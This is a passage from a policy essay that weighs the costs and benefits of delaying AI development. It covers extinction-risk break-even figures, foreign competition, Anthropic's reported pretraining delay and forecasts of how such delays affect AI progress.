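The calculations so far treat a delay as affecting all of the risk. If development continues abroad, an American delay affects only part of it. Suppose a one-year worldwide delay would lower the risk of extinction by 0.2pp, and half of that reduction would come from delaying American developers. An American delay alone would then lower the risk by 0.1pp, barely above the 0.095pp needed to justify it. If foreign developers sped up and canceled a fifth of that reduction, the remaining 0.08pp would be too little.

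The delay would also lead to fewer American deaths, because Americans could buy medicines that foreign AI discovered. An analyst who assumes that foreign AI is advanced enough to cause a catastrophe should also assume that it could cure some people. If these medicines saved a third of the 300,000 people who would otherwise have died, the break-even would fall to about 0.066 percentage points and the delay would pass the cost-benefit test again. But other countries would get the profits from the new technology, and possibly military advantages as well.

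Chevalier warns that other countries may respond differently to research than to restrictions. If the United States pays for safety research, other countries may spend less on their own, but they can still use the American results. If it restricts AI development, they may deliberately take more risk to capture the economic benefits the United States has given up. Chevalier thinks countries where people gain more from extra income are the most likely to do this.

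Jones's first model shows how large this difference could be. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, Americans should not run the AI at all. In a country with half of America's consumption per person, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so its government should run the AI for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, which would kill Americans too. The example assumes that the two countries' people differ only in income, but it shows why even a foreign government that valued its citizens' lives might not follow an American pause.

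Safety research is partly subject to this problem too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that selfish actors who want to survive should still accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. If better safety techniques lead them to launch AGI sooner, sharing those techniques might not reduce the risk.

A delay could also give the lead to a more careless developer. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the system itself, but only 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, losing the race raises the risk by 20 percentage points. If a one-year delay raises the chance of losing by 1 percentage point, it adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, about twice what the delay must remove to break even. AI companies have an interest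 in believing that they are the safest developers, so a government should ask for evidence before accepting such numbers.

### How much time does a delay buy?

A recent decision by the American AI company Anthropic shows that a delay in training one model can be much longer than the delay it causes in AI progress. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft.

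The next day, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though the forecasters think their model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

If the benefits of AI are also delayed by two and a half days, the cost to Americans is small. In the middle row of the table, the postponement must cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 150,000 to break even. It might do so by preventing the theft of one dangerous model, even if the extra days had no other value. Counting the delay as six weeks would overstate both the lost benefits and the extra time for safety research elsewhere by a factor of about 17.

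Amodei also proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. This would slow the process in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. If cures and growth were delayed as much, the rule would have to lower the risk by 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points to be justified. Even the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company used it throughout the period of rapid progress, roughly ten times the effect of the six-week training delay.

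### What a leading country can change

The case for acting alone is stronger for a country that leads in AI than for one that is behind. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A country with a six-month lead could spend two months on testing and still be ahead, but not if it spent a year.

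Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive. A developer can pause while it is ahead without a new regulator or a treaty, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government could get a similar result by asking all its leading companies to wait together, so that none loses ground to another. But this would have some of the dangers of a government moratorium, including that it could last too long.

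Leaders may also change what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competitors often copy a leading company's safety practices to attract staff and customers. In his experience, rivals became more interested in a practice after job candidates turned them down for lacking it. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence comes from competition between companies, and a foreign government that wants a military advantage may care much less about what job candidates think.

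Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations fail, he thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it can without losing its lead. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

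Even if every country joins, a long delay has to remove a lot of risk to justify its cost. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and each year of delay costs the amount in the middle row of the table, the delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 1 percentage point. Ten years of safety research might plausibly achieve that if the risk is 5%, since it would mean removing nearly a fifth of it, but if the risk is 1%, the research would have to remove almost all of it.

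A short American pause could be worth far more as a step toward such an agreement than for the time it gains. Suppose a two-month pause is as bad for Americans as a 0.016 percentage point increase in extinction risk, and an agreement, net of its costs, is as good for them as a 1 percentage point decrease. The pause then breaks even if it raises the chance of an agreement by 1.6 percentage points. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the dangers will be easier to see as AI systems approach it. If he is right, a later pause might help negotiations more than one now, provided the United States still has a lead to give up.
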